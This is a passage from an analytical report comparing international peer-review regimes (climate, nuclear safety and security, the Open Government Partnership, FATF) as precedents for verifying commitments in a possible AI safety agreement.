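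Kyoto's penalty gave Canada a reason to leave, so a softer agreement may keep in some countries that expect to miss their targets. But the American case shows that a government opposed to the goal itself can find even a duty to report too burdensome. According to the Center for American Progress, projections of the American emissions cut by 2035 fell from 38–56 per cent to 26–35 per cent within about a year. No reviewer could have prevented that, and a binding target probably would not have either.

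### Counting in tonnes

Reviewers can establish all this about Paris because emissions have a common unit. Scientists convert methane, nitrous oxide and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause about the same warming over a century. A tonne causes about the same warming wherever it comes from, so UNEP can add up every country's emissions, which came to 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. It can also add up countries' contributions and calculate that, for 2035, they fall 16 billion tonnes short of its most ambitious scenario. Even if a government reports badly, outsiders can estimate much of the country's total from its use of coal, oil and gas.

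Comparing contributions in tonnes of emissions has weaknesses. The 2025 total is uncertain by 5.5 billion tonnes either way, and emissions from forests and farmland are especially hard to estimate. Contributions can also be hard to compare because governments choose what to promise. Barrett and Dannenberg observed that some of the first contributions limited total emissions, while others limited emissions per unit of GDP or relative to a forecast. Of the first 36 contributions in the 2025 round, 22 had targets covering all major sectors of the economy and 14 covered only some. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) reports that governments in Antalya again failed to agree on guidance about what a contribution should contain. With some assumptions, analysts can still convert most of these promises into tonnes.

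AI safety has no common unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide, which is a problem for any proposed Paris-style agreement on AI. A government could report how many models it had tested, how many inspectors it employed or how much it spent, but these figures measure activity, not risk. Ten careful tests of harmless models do not make up for failing to test one dangerous one. The computing power used to train a model is easier to count, but two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in what they can do and how well their developers control them. Reviewers could still question each government about its testing, but they could not add up the answers to measure the remaining risk.

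## Peer review of nuclear safety and security

Nuclear safety has no common unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide either. Major accidents are too rare for a yearly count to measure safety, and governments keep many details of their plants secret to protect the plants from sabotage. Governments have still reviewed one another's nuclear safety since 1999, under a treaty that requires them to take part. Between 2010 and 2016, they also made voluntary pledges at four summits on keeping nuclear material away from terrorists.

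### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl disaster. It binds members to general principles for civil nuclear power plants on land, such as separating the regulator from the bodies that promote nuclear power, but leaves the technical rules to each government. About every three years, members must report on how they apply the principles and submit the report for review by the other members, who meet at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna.

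The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) describes the latest review cycle. Members had to file their national reports by 1 September 2025, send written questions about other members' reports by 15 December, and answer the questions they received by 16 March 2026. They met for two weeks in April. For the first week they split into seven country groups, each of which included countries with large nuclear programmes, countries with small ones and countries with no plants. Each government was supposed to present its report to its group and take further questions, and the group then agreed on a written review by consensus. The groups recorded slightly more praise (22 good practices and 207 "areas of good performance") than requests to do better (164 "challenges" and 57 suggestions).

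Most of the review meeting is closed to outsiders. Journalists may attend only the opening session and the part of the final session in which members adopt a public summary. The country groups meet in private. According to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2023), letting delegations join the groups by video might have helped more countries take part, but members decided against it after the IAEA identified a risk to confidentiality. The IAEA publishes each national report 90 days after the meeting unless the government concerned objects.

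The Convention has no penalties. If a government files no report or does nothing about a challenge, other governments will probably do little more than ask about it again three years later.

### Who takes part, and what keeps coming up

The official summaries allow a comparison of the last two meetings.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 91 | 98 |
| Attended the meeting | 81 | 87 |
| Filed no national report | 8 | 13 |
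| Filed late | 9 | 11 |
| Asked no written questions | 30 | 33 |
| Written questions asked | 5,112 | 5,481 |
| Questions never answered | 72 | 79 |

Members asked one another far more questions than governments do under the Paris Agreement. The 2026 total was about 56 written questions per member, compared with about five for each country under review at the June 2026 climate session. Most answers arrived on time, although some were "without technical substance", according to the 2023 summary.

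The absences matter less than they appear to in the table, because none of the governments that stayed away or filed no report in 2026 has a nuclear power plant. Other lapses are more worrying. China, which has one of the world's largest nuclear programmes, filed late. Bangladesh, which was building its first plant, did not answer the questions it received, and it missed its own country group session in 2023. Iran has a power reactor but has never joined the Convention. The presidents of three successive review meetings have noted that too many members do only part of what the process requires.

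Several findings have also recurred. World Nuclear News' *IAEA calls for ‘commitment and vigilance’ on safety* lists the main concerns of the 2017 meeting, which included supply chains, staffing and emergency planning across borders. All three came up again in 2023 and 2026. Some of these problems could recur even if the reviews work, because experienced staff keep retiring and war has made emergency planning harder. The public summaries do not link the challenges to particular countries, so an outsider cannot tell whether one government has ignored the same advice for nine years or several governments have each solved the problem while others ran into it.

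Because members adopt the summary by consensus, a government can also keep criticism of itself out. Russian forces have occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant since March 2022. At the 2023 meeting, 41 members signed a statement condemning Russia's actions, according to the UK government's *Ukraine joint statement from the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023). The official summary mentions the armed conflict in Ukraine but not Russia's part in it. In the *Joint Like-Minded Statement* (2023), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), a group of governments regretted that the summary did not accurately reflect the discussions.

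In 2026 Russia tried to report on the plant as its own. The *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) rejected this and warned that it could undermine the whole peer review process. The summary covers the dispute in a footnote, which notes that some members made "disagreeing statements".

A government can, however, publicise a favourable review. VATESI, the Lithuanian regulator, announced in *Lithuania’s success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* that all the participants had agreed that Lithuania was properly fulfilling its obligations. That may well be true, but few readers could check it against what the other delegations said.

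### What reviewers told Japan in 2007

A government can also invite the IAEA to send a team of foreign regulators to examine the country's own regulator. Japan did so four years before the Fukushima Daiichi accident of March 2011, in which a tsunami cut power to the plant's cooling systems and three reactors melted down.

Japan's regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). According to the IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*, the government had set it up in 2001 inside the economy ministry's energy agency. That ministry also promoted nuclear power, so NISA belonged to an organisation with an interest in keeping reactors running.

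In June 2007 ten experts from nine countries, led by the head of the French regulator, spent six days in Japan with a small IAEA staff. They worked from a self-assessment by NISA, Japan's nuclear regulator, interviewed officials and watched an inspection. Their published report, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (IAEA, 2007), describes such a mission as a way for regulators to learn from each other, and "neither an inspection nor an audit".

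The team called NISA "effectively independent" of the energy agency. It noted that the law required the minister to put safety first if safety and promotion conflicted. Its only advice about NISA's independence was a suggestion that future legislation could reflect it more clearly. It formally recommended that Japan clarify how NISA shared its work with the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body that wrote safety guides and double-checked NISA's licensing decisions. It also encouraged NISA to keep building relations with industry that were "frank and open yet formal".

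Later accounts make this advice sound much tougher. The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011), published three months after the accident, claimed that the IAEA had told Japan in 2007 to make sure its regulator was independent. The IAEA's fact-finding mission to Fukushima also wrote that the 2007 team had highlighted the issue. The team did raise it, but a minister who read the report in 2008 could reasonably have concluded that the regulator was independent enough.

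### What Japan did with the advice

An earthquake struck Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, one of the plants the team had visited, a few weeks after the visit. It caused a fire and a radiation leak, and NISA spent much of its time for years afterwards checking how well the country's reactors could withstand earthquakes.

IAEA guidelines call for a follow-up visit after about two years. The government's inquiry into the accident reported in *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, published by Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, that NISA invited the team in August 2009 to return in February 2010. In November NISA asked for a postponement, and it had not sent a new invitation by the time of the accident. Spain, which had its first visit a year later than Japan, had already arranged its follow-up for January 2011.

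NISA's officials said they were busy with the earthquake checks and wanted to finish a broader review of nuclear regulation first. One admitted they had not prepared properly for the points the team had raised. The officials had also come to think they should invite the team back only once they were confident they had dealt with its advice to some extent. This rule lets a government avoid outside scrutiny until it has made progress.

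NISA had also chosen what the team would look at. The inquiry compared Japan with eight other countries and found that all eight, unlike Japan, had let reviewers use the IAEA's requirements for nuclear emergencies as a standard. Poor emergency planning turned out to be one of Japan's main failings in 2011.

Some advice led to no changes. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator, told the Associated Press (2016) that the IAEA had raised problems with Japan's inspections in 2007 and that Japan never acted on them.

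The inquiries that followed the accident were much harsher than the 2007 team. The *Executive Summary of the Final Report* of the government's inquiry found it hard to say that NISA had done its job properly, and said that Japan's regulators had known they needed to revise their rules in light of IAEA standards but had mostly failed to do so. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, a separate parliamentary inquiry described the relationship between NISA and TEPCO, which ran Fukushima Daiichi, as "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator served the company it was supposed to control. Scientific American quotes the same inquiry's finding that the regulators knew plants needed reinforcement to meet new guidelines but left it to the operator to act.

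A follow-up visit would still probably not have prevented the accident. The 2007 team's five priorities concerned the division of roles, human error, staffing, relations with industry, and management, not tsunamis. If the second visit had gone ahead in February 2010, Japan would have had only thirteen months to reform its regulator, and the new regulator would then have had to make TEPCO protect the plant.

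TEPCO's experience is another reason for doubt, because the company did invite its reviewers back. In 2008 a team from the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an industry body, found that TEPCO's headquarters had no document defining safety culture and that staff were unclear about the idea. TEPCO adopted seven principles, handed out a booklet and ran training. In October 2010 the reviewers returned and gave TEPCO's work on safety culture the highest of three grades, which meant that the problem was solved or soon would be. TEPCO had largely done what the reviewers asked, but five months later a tsunami overwhelmed one of its plants. The government's inquiry concluded that TEPCO had not adequately prepared the plant for a tsunami larger than its design assumed.

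### A second review, after the accident

In 2012 Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, NISA, with a new one outside the economy ministry. Pressure from abroad may have helped a little. Eco-Business' *Japan’s nuclear regulatory reform may be easier said than done* reports that in June 2011 the head of the IAEA publicly asked to send a follow-up mission, although the agency normally waits for a government's consent. But the government could see without a foreign review that the old system had failed, because three reactors had melted down and more than 160,000 people had been evacuated.

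When an IAEA team finally returned in January 2016, it found that the new regulator had shown independence and transparency (IAEA, 2016), but it again criticised inspections and staff skills. This time the regulator's chairman publicly accepted the criticism, parliament changed the inspection law in 2017, and a new inspection system began in 2020. A follow-up team came to check how Japan had responded to the 13 recommendations and 13 suggestions, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry association.

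The inspection reform is fairly good evidence that a review can change policy, because the reviewers had asked for it and the problem had gone unaddressed since 2007. As with Ireland's jobseeker interviews and Belgium's pensions, the advice was useful to people in the country who already wanted a change. The body that received the advice in 2007 had little reason to question its own position.

### How a stricter rule became a declaration

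After Fukushima, Switzerland wanted the Convention itself to become stricter. In December 2013 it proposed an amendment requiring governments to ensure that new plants were designed and built to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminate land outside the plant for a long time. The same objectives would also apply to existing plants, to identify and carry out "appropriate safety improvements", although upgrading old reactors can be very expensive.

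In April 2014 two-thirds of the members voting agreed to hold a conference on the proposal. The elEconomista article *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step* reports that an amendment needed the same majority, and quotes a European diplomat as saying that opponents saw the issue as a matter of national sovereignty. Opponents also argued that an amendment would get stuck in national parliaments (The Japan Times, 2015). The United States and Russia both opposed it.

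In the opening speech, which appears in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), the conference's president, Argentina's ambassador Rafael Grossi, also warned against ending up with a "two tiered" system. An amendment would have bound only the governments that ratified it, so the countries most reluctant to upgrade their reactors could have stayed under the old rules. This is a weakness of amending a treaty, although members that ratified would still have had a stronger duty than before.

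Members had agreed to proceed by consensus, and on 9 February 2015 they dropped Switzerland's proposed amendment and unanimously adopted the non-binding Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety. Its wording on new plants is close to the amendment's and in places more detailed. For existing plants, governments are to assess safety regularly and make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements in good time. The principles guide governments only "as appropriate", so a government that rejects an upgrade as impractical does not break any rule.

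Hans Wanner, Switzerland's top nuclear safety official, gave two different verdicts on the outcome. In Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*, he said that without the support of the big nuclear countries, the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved". In ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, a statement from his own agency, he called the result a success for Switzerland and for nuclear safety worldwide. Both views are defensible, because Switzerland failed to get a binding rule but got most of its principles into a text that every member accepted.

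The declaration also gave reviewers more specific topics to ask about, because members agreed to cover its principles in their national reports. Although they had no legal duty to do so, all but one of the members with operating plants had covered the principles in their reports by 2023. The remaining member explained its position in its presentation instead. It is much harder to show that the declaration made any reactor safer, because most governments with nuclear plants had already carried out or promised new safety checks after Fukushima, and operators had begun making improvements.

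### Pledges at the Nuclear Security Summits

Nuclear security means protecting nuclear material and plants from theft and sabotage, whereas nuclear safety is mainly about accidents. President Obama held the first Nuclear Security Summit in Washington in 2010, and others followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. These summits are a close precedent for the AI summits, because leaders attended in person and most of their commitments were voluntary.

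Each Nuclear Security Summit ended with a joint statement that every government could accept. Kutchesfahani and Davenport (2018) describe these statements as "more symbolic than substantive" and attribute most of the tangible progress to national pledges. Before the first summit, Obama had asked leaders to bring "house gifts", meaning actions their own countries would take. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*, these included returning weapons-usable material to the country that supplied it, training security staff and updating national laws. At the next summit, each government reported on its progress. Over six years, governments made more than 935 separate commitments.

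*Assessing the Nuclear Security Summit* (Davenport 2012) reports that by March 2012 governments had completed about 80 per cent of the pledges they made at the 2010 Nuclear Security Summit. An account of the Seoul summit published by Scoop, a New Zealand news site, puts the figure at 90 per cent. The lower figure is probably more reliable, because it comes from two non-governmental organisations that tracked the pledges and published their assessment. Even so, outsiders depended heavily on what governments chose to disclose. *2010 Nuclear Security Summit National Commitment Implementation* (Cann 2012), a related paper by one of the people who worked on the count, relied mainly on published sources.

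Both figures are far higher than the completion rate for the European Semester's recommendations. The tasks were very different, but a large part of the gap must come from who wrote them. The European Commission drafted the recommendations, whereas leaders attending the summits chose their own pledges and could pick ones they would finish before the next summit.

Nobody seems to have counted how many of the 2010 pledges were easy or already under way, so it is unclear how much of the 80 per cent was new action. Michelle Cann and Kelsey Davenport, who did the counting, were cautious about what it meant. In comments reposted by the SASS Institute (2012), Cann said that the existing commitments "will not get the job done", and Davenport said that they were never meant to be comprehensive.

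Some pledges were substantial. In 2010 Ukraine promised to give up all its highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a bomb, and the last of it left the country in March 2012, days before the Seoul summit. The timing suggests the deadline mattered. But the United States also helped pay for the removal and for a new research facility, so it is hard to separate the effect of the promise from that of the money, as with Austria's employment programmes.

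The summits may also have strengthened binding law. In 2005 governments agreed to amend the main treaty on protecting nuclear material, but for years too few of them ratified the amendment for it to take effect. Leaders at successive summits urged ratification, and the amendment entered into force in May 2016, about five weeks after the last summit. Parliaments might have ratified it anyway, but regular meetings of leaders gave ministries a reason to give a technical treaty higher priority.

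The process had little peer review in the OECD's sense. Governments described their own progress, and no team of examiners questioned them about it. For the last summit, the White House's *Nuclear Security Summit 2016* (2016) compiled highlights from these reports but did little to test them. The summits also depended on governments' willingness to attend. Russia, which has one of the world's two largest stocks of nuclear weapons material, withdrew from the preparations for the 2016 summit. According to the Global Summitry Project's *Improving Nuclear Security* (2021), the remaining "hard cases" were still unresolved at that time.

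### Reporting after the leaders stopped meeting

After 2016 there were no more summits at which leaders would have to explain unkept promises. Twenty-one countries did join a statement that set out a standard form for reporting to the IAEA on their civilian stocks of highly enriched uranium and their efforts to reduce them. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, surveyed six of these countries that held such uranium. Only Australia and Norway had ever used the form, and none of the six used it in 2023.

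Most of the six governments didn't comply with a modest request they had volunteered for, though six is a small sample and they may have reported on other pledges elsewhere. By contrast, members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety are still filing reports thirty years after it entered into force. The Convention requires reports and sets the date of the next meeting, while the summits depended on one president's interest and the availability of some fifty leaders.

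### Accidents that did not happen

Defenders of nuclear peer review can fairly object that its successes go unseen. If a Canadian regulator's question leads another country to install a backup pump that later prevents a meltdown, the public will probably never hear about it.

The accident record also cannot show whether the reviews work. Suppose that without the Convention, a major accident would happen at a nuclear power plant once every 15 years on average, and that the reviews halve that rate. The expected number of accidents over the Convention's 30 years would then be two without the reviews and one with them. There has been one, at Fukushima. If accidents happen independently of each other, the chance of exactly one in 30 years is about 27 per cent if the reviews do nothing and about 37 per cent if they halve the risk. A single accident is therefore only weak evidence that the reviews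 reduce the risk, and it would take many more decades of data to find out whether they do.

The best remaining evidence is changes in rules, staffing and equipment, but outsiders can seldom link these to a question asked in a closed meeting.

### Confidentiality and public pressure

The argument for confidentiality is that regulators will discuss a weak inspection system or a badly protected pump more openly if their answers won't be published or help a saboteur. Comley made a similar argument about the OECD's economic reviews. The official summaries describe the country group discussions as "lively and frank", but the participants wrote those summaries. The number of written questions is better evidence. Members ask many more than governments do in the climate process, where the exchanges are public, and confidentiality may be one reason. Another is that specialists who know each other's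 work run the nuclear reviews and have had decades of practice.

Confidentiality also prevents people from using a review's findings to win arguments at home, as ministers, courts and campaigners in Belgium and Germany did with international figures and goals. A Japanese campaigner who wanted an independent regulator in 2008 could have read the IAEA's report, which was public, but in it a team of foreign experts said that the regulator was already independent. Publishing a review is of little use if the reviewers are too polite, and they may be more polite when they know that it will be published.

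Governments can publish part of a peer review and keep the rest confidential. Before the 2023 meeting, most members of the Convention had put their national reports on their regulators' websites, and several had also published the questions they received and their answers. They still took part in the closed discussions. The governments that publish may be the ones with the least to hide, so their example doesn't prove that others would stay as frank if they had to publish too. But it suggests that members could publish the challenges each country receives, and whether it has dealt with the previous ones, while keeping the discussion itself and any details useful to an attacker confidential.

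## National action plans in the Open Government Partnership

Eight governments, including the United States and the United Kingdom, founded the Open Government Partnership with civil society leaders in 2011 to make governments more transparent and accountable. According to its *OGP Data Dashboard*, the partnership had 73 countries and 143 local governments as members in July 2026. It publishes its members' plans, expert assessments of those plans and the letters it sends to governments that break its rules, whereas nuclear regulators question one another in private.

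Membership is voluntary, and each national government that joins writes an action plan. The Partnership's experts, rather than other governments, do the main assessment. They score every promise separately, so readers can see how often governments keep promises they chose themselves, and how often keeping them changes anything.

### How reviewers score a promise

A government must write its plan with civil society, a process the Partnership calls co-creation. At a minimum, it must set up a forum where officials and outsiders meet at least every six months, and tell contributors how it considered their suggestions. The plan lists commitments, each with a lead institution, milestones and dates.

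The Partnership's review body, the Independent Reporting Mechanism, usually assesses a plan soon after the government submits it and again when the plan ends. According to the Open Government Partnership, the reviewers read documents and interview people in the country, and the government and the public can comment on the draft assessment.

The first score, ambition, measures how much a commitment could change if the government carried it out. Reviewers judge this mostly from the text of the plan. They give the other two scores at the end. The Open Government Partnership's *IRM Results Report* (2021), a template for reviewers, defines both. For completion, a commitment can be "not started", "limited", "substantial" or "complete", or there may be no evidence. A commitment can be rated "substantial" with notable progress on only some of its milestones, as long as that progress contributed significantly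 to the objective.

Reviewers grade early results as "no notable results", "moderate" or "significant", based on whether practices, policies or institutions changed. A result counts as significant only if reviewers clearly expect it to last. The definitions of "moderate" and "significant" are otherwise almost identical, so the choice between them depends heavily on the individual reviewer's judgment.

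### Two Dutch promises about algorithms

The Netherlands made commitments about government algorithms in two consecutive plans, so the scoring is easy to follow.

In its plan for 2018 to 2020, the Dutch government promised to write guidelines on making algorithms public and to publish one to three algorithms. It expected to spend €25,000 to €50,000 a year. Open Government Partnership's *Open Algorithms (NL0031)* records that the reviewers thought the commitment was unlikely to significantly change thinking about algorithms in central government but could be an important first step. They rated its potential impact "moderate", which the Partnership's database lists as high ambition. A task force met twice, but the officials involved had other priorities and little time. The reviewers found no evidence of any guidelines or published algorithms and graded completion "limited".

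In the next plan, for 2020 to 2022, the government committed instead to developing a method for assessing how an algorithm affects human rights, improving its terms for buying algorithms from companies, and working on common definitions and an overview of tools. According to Open Government Partnership's *Improve government purchase and use of algorithms (NL0050)*, the reviewers rated the commitment's potential "modest", which the database lists as low ambition. They pointed out that the plan did not say whether agencies would have to use the new method or publish the results.

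This time the government achieved most of its milestones, including the human rights assessment, although the reviewers could not verify the work on purchasing. They graded completion "substantial" and the effect on openness "marginal", a grade from an earlier version of the scale. Even the "marginal" grade was for something the government had not promised, an online register where agencies list the algorithms they use, which had 109 entries in April 2023.

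The reviewers may have had some influence here. Their early assessment of the plan suggested looking at where disclosure was most needed and cited Amsterdam's algorithm register as an example. But Amsterdam had helped to write the plan, so the government could have got the idea directly from the city. The government also had plenty of reasons to act without the Partnership. A Dutch court had recently banned SyRI, an algorithm the government used to detect fraud, and the country's Court of Audit had criticised agencies for paying too little attention to bias.

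An outside audit supports the low grade. In October 2024 the Court of Audit reported that 70 government organisations were using or had used 433 AI systems, of which only 5 per cent were in the register, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. The auditors checked what share of the systems the public could see, which is a much harder test than whether a register exists. Agencies did not have to register all of them, however, and 167 were still experimental. The Dutch data protection authority has since called for registration to be mandatory for government bodies. About 1,000 algorithms were registered by then, according to Privacy-Web's *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter*.

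Commitments like these are rare. The Partnership's members have made 159 commitments on digital governance, less than 3 per cent of the total, and these cover disinformation and online freedoms as well as AI. The two Dutch commitments concern how a government uses algorithms, not how companies develop frontier AI. The same is true of the reform agenda that the Partnership published in February 2026, before the AI summit in India.

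### From completed promises to changed practice

Most commitments get further than the first Dutch one, but few change much. The Partnership's dashboard gives these shares for all commitments reviewers have assessed since it began, including those of local governments.

| | June 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 40% of 4,615 | 43% of 4,646 |
| Substantially or fully completed | 60% of 3,055 | 57% of 4,252 |
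| Made government significantly more open | 23% of 2,537 | 15% of 3,377 |

In the 2026 figures, governments substantially or fully completed about 11 of every 20 commitments, and about three of every 20 made government significantly more open. Reviewers have not scored every commitment on every measure, so the two figures cover overlapping but not identical groups. If the groups are similar, at most about one in four completed commitments made government significantly more open.

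Weaker results among recent commitments cannot fully explain the fall from 23 to 15 per cent. The percentages imply that the number of commitments with strong results also fell, from roughly 580 in 2024 to roughly 510 in 2026, even though reviewers had assessed 840 more commitments by then. Weak new commitments would lower the percentage but not the number, so the Partnership must have removed or reclassified some of the older ones. The 2026 dashboard includes no explanation of the change.

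*OGP Vital Signs* (Falla Lopez 2021), an in-house study of nearly 200 national plans from 2012 to 2020, found a similar pattern. Governments substantially or fully completed about two-thirds of their commitments, and about one in five led to significant changes in government practice. Neither rate had improved over time. Only 7 per cent of commitments had the potential to be transformative. The study counts a commitment as ambitious if it has moderate or transformative potential, so the 2018 Dutch promise qualifies.

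Falla Lopez also found no clear relationship between ambition and completion, but ambition was the best predictor of results. A plan made up entirely of ambitious commitments had about a third more strong early results than a plan with none. Completion rates are therefore a poor guide to whether a plan was worth writing. In a preliminary analysis cited in Open Government Partnership's *Beyond the Basics*, lack of finance accounted for nearly half of the commitments that were late or had not started.

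The Partnership mainly defends these figures by saying that they understate what it achieves. Reviewers look only at changes during the plan, and Falla Lopez argues that many results take years to appear. That is a fair point about a new law on company ownership, for example, which may pass in the last month of a plan. But some results also disappear after the review. Schuman (2025), in *United States' 2022-2024 Results Report*, complains that the next administration reversed what the United States had achieved under its last plan and in effect disbanded the federal advisory committee on open government, which Schuman had co-chaired and so has a stake in. Nobody can know how much the figures understate or overstate lasting results until reviewers go back several years later. They have started to do this for a few countries, with reports on long-term change in Kenya and Spain in 2025/26.

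### How independent the reviewers are

The Independent Reporting Mechanism is part of the Open Government Partnership, the organisation whose success it measures. A panel of three outside experts oversees its methods and handles conflicts of interest. The *Independent Reporting Mechanism Accountability Report 2025/26* (2026) mentions two conflict-of-interest cases in a year, one of them an actual conflict over a commitment that was due for assessment. But major changes to how the reviewers work also need approval from the Partnership's Steering Committee, which includes member governments.

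The reviews are gentle in tone. The template instructs reviewers to avoid words like "must" in their recommendations and write that a country "can consider" something instead. In the accountability report, one government official says the review body is "not police, it's a partner".

However, the scores themselves don't look flattering. Only 15 per cent of commitments had strong results, and the Dutch reviewers gave the register about as much credit as it deserved. The larger problem is that governments decide what the reviewers score. Schuman says the objectives the United States met were largely tasks the government had already set for itself, much like the reforms in the French and German social plans.

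There is some evidence that governments follow the reviewers' advice. According to Falla Lopez, governments carry out about half of the reviewers' main recommendations, and plans that follow all of them are about 25 per cent more ambitious than plans that follow none. Falla Lopez warns that many other factors could explain the difference, and a government that already wants an ambitious plan will probably find the advice easier to follow.

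Open Government Partnership's *Netherlands Action Plan Review 2023–2027* (2024) found substantial potential in only one of the latest Dutch plan's 17 commitments and criticised some for stopping at research or training. The government later revised the plan, and Open Government Partnership's *The Netherlands Midterm Review 2023–2027* (2026) found that the share of commitments with at least modest potential had risen from 41 to 60 per cent. The timing is consistent with the first review having prompted the improvement, but several of the new commitments were still exploratory, and so far the improvement is only in what the government has promised.

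### Members compared with non-members

To see whether membership itself might change policy, Falla Lopez compares outside organisations' ratings of members and non-members. Since 2011, members had improved more than non-members on publishing budgets, opening up government contracts and revealing who really owns companies.

Members had improved whether or not they had made commitments on those subjects, which weakens the case that the plans caused the improvement. Countries must meet eligibility criteria to join, and governments that want to join are probably already more interested in openness. Comparing members with each other avoids some of this problem. Members with commitments on company ownership had improved slightly more than members without them, but on contracting, how well members did in the Partnership was unrelated to how much they improved. Falla Lopez does not claim to have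 shown causation in any of these cases.

The Open Government Partnership's more recent *Opening Public Budgets* reports that members' budget transparency rose by 14 per cent between 2010 and 2025 on an independent survey. Without the figure for non-members, we can't tell how much of that rise would have happened anyway.

Falla Lopez's most useful finding may be that plans had higher completion rates and more significant results when governments discussed them regularly with a forum of officials and civil society members, even after the study controlled for region and quality of governance. This may be because governments willing to hold such meetings are keener on reform. But people who helped write a commitment also have a reason to keep asking about it, and they live in the country, unlike a foreign examiner.

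### What happens when a government stops taking part

Until 2026, if a government published no new plan within a year of the last one's end, the Open Government Partnership told it in a public letter that it had acted "contrary to process". The Partnership sent 16 such letters in February 2023, for this and other lapses, according to its own list. Breaking the rules in two consecutive plan cycles led to a formal review, and three years without a plan normally led to "inactive" status. Trinidad and Tobago received its first letter in 2014, became inactive in December 2018 and lost its membership in 2019. In early 2023, the Open Government Partnership (2023) gave El Salvador and Malta, both already inactive, until 24 March to submit a plan or be withdrawn.

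The Partnership was slower to act against the United States. E Pluribus Unum's *Open Government Partnership puts United States under review* (2019) reports that it did place the country under review in January 2019 for missing a deadline. The government then produced a plan for 2019 to 2022. In 2023 the Partnership's chief executive acknowledged that the United States had broken the minimum rules in both writing and carrying out that plan, but did not place it under review again. This may be because both lapses belonged to the same plan cycle.

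In March 2025, eleven American organisations asked the Open Government Partnership to review the new administration. The Partnership's Steering Committee, of which the United States was a member, refused, citing a lack of precedent, according to E Pluribus Unum's *Coalition asks Open Government Partnership to place the U.S. government under review* (2025). On 1 July, campaigners filed a formal complaint under a separate procedure for governments that violate the Partnership's principles. The case was still open when the United States left the Partnership on 15 January 2026. The Open Government Partnership (2026) closed it less than three weeks later because the procedure applies only to members.

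In the withdrawal letter, the U.S. General Services Administration (2026) rejected the idea that any international body could "pass judgment upon the elected Government of the United States". It also argued that the Partnership let governments project an "illusion of reform", and some American campaigners had made a similar criticism of their own government. Like the Paris Agreement, the Partnership had no serious penalties, but the United States still withdrew from both.

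The Partnership sometimes uses its strongest sanction, as when it permanently suspended Georgia in April 2026 under the same complaints procedure. A government that is suspended or withdraws loses its place in the organisation and some of its reputation, but no money.

The rules for missing plans changed on 4 February 2026, three weeks after the American withdrawal. Open Government Partnership's *Updating OGPʼs Action Framework to be Future Ready and Fit-for-Purpose* (2026) replaces the fixed plan with individual commitments that governments can submit at any time. A government now stays in good standing on this count as long as it does not go more than 12 months without a commitment under way. After two years without one, it goes on a public watch list. After three it loses its vote, and after four it automatically loses its membership.

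Automatic steps give the Steering Committee less room to spare a powerful member. But the Partnership cleared every country's record, so the first notices can't go out before February 2027 and no country can lose membership for inactivity before 2030. A subcommittee still decides whether to act on serious failures to involve civil society.

Governments had a large part in writing these rules. The UK government (2026) co-chaired the task force, which began consulting members in May 2025, when the United Kingdom was itself still under review. The Partnership had placed the country under review in 2021 because its plan fell short on public influence, and did not lift the review until July 2025. The Independent reports that the Partnership had also threatened to list the country as inactive. The UK government reasonably argued that the old timetable was too rigid, and many other members agreed.

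The reviewers have stopped producing early assessments of plans submitted after 4 February 2026 while they adapt their methods, though they still publish reports on results. Open Government Partnership's *FAQs on the updated Action Framework 2026* (2026) says this is "not a retreat" from accountability. Governments may now also change or drop a commitment at any point if their forum of officials and outsiders agrees. This is sensible when circumstances change, but if reviewers leave dropped commitments out of the count, the completion rate will rise even if governments complete no more commitments than before.

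## Financial crime rules: peer review backed by a blacklist

Suspension from the Open Government Partnership costs a government no money, but a bad review from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) can be expensive, even though FATF's rules are also soft law and it cannot fine anyone. The G7 governments set up FATF in 1989 to fight money laundering, which means disguising the proceeds of crime as legitimate income. It later took on the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. FATF has only 40 members, including Russia, which is suspended, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, most of them through nine regional bodies.

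FATF supplements ordinary peer review with a detailed common standard for what every government should have in place and a public list of governments that fall well short of it.

### One evaluation

The standard consists of 40 recommendations. For instance, a government should make it a crime to finance terrorism, and require banks to check their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. According to FATF (2022), evaluators give each country two sets of ratings. They grade its laws and institutions against the 40 recommendations, from "compliant" down to "non-compliant". They also grade how well the system works in practice, on eleven outcomes, from "high" to "low". Both scales have four grades, and the top two count as satisfactory.

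Company ownership shows the difference between the two sets. A country can get a good grade for having a law that makes companies record who really owns them. To get a good grade for results, it has to show that investigators can quickly obtain accurate ownership records.

The evaluators are experts from several other governments. They first review the country's laws to decide what to focus on during their visit. After the visit, they draft a report and discuss it with the country's government. Members then debate the report at a plenary meeting before FATF publishes it. Countries have had an evaluation about once a decade, but FATF is shortening the cycle. Between evaluations, governments report on how they are fixing the weaknesses, and those that did badly report more often. Governments can also raise their grades by passing new laws.

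Very poor results can lead to a special review. Under the criteria FATF described in 2022, a country qualifies if it fails 20 of the 40 recommendations, or three of the six that FATF considers most basic. It also qualifies if it gets low grades on six of the eleven outcomes, or low or moderate grades on nine, with at least two low. It then has some time to improve before FATF decides whether to name it publicly.

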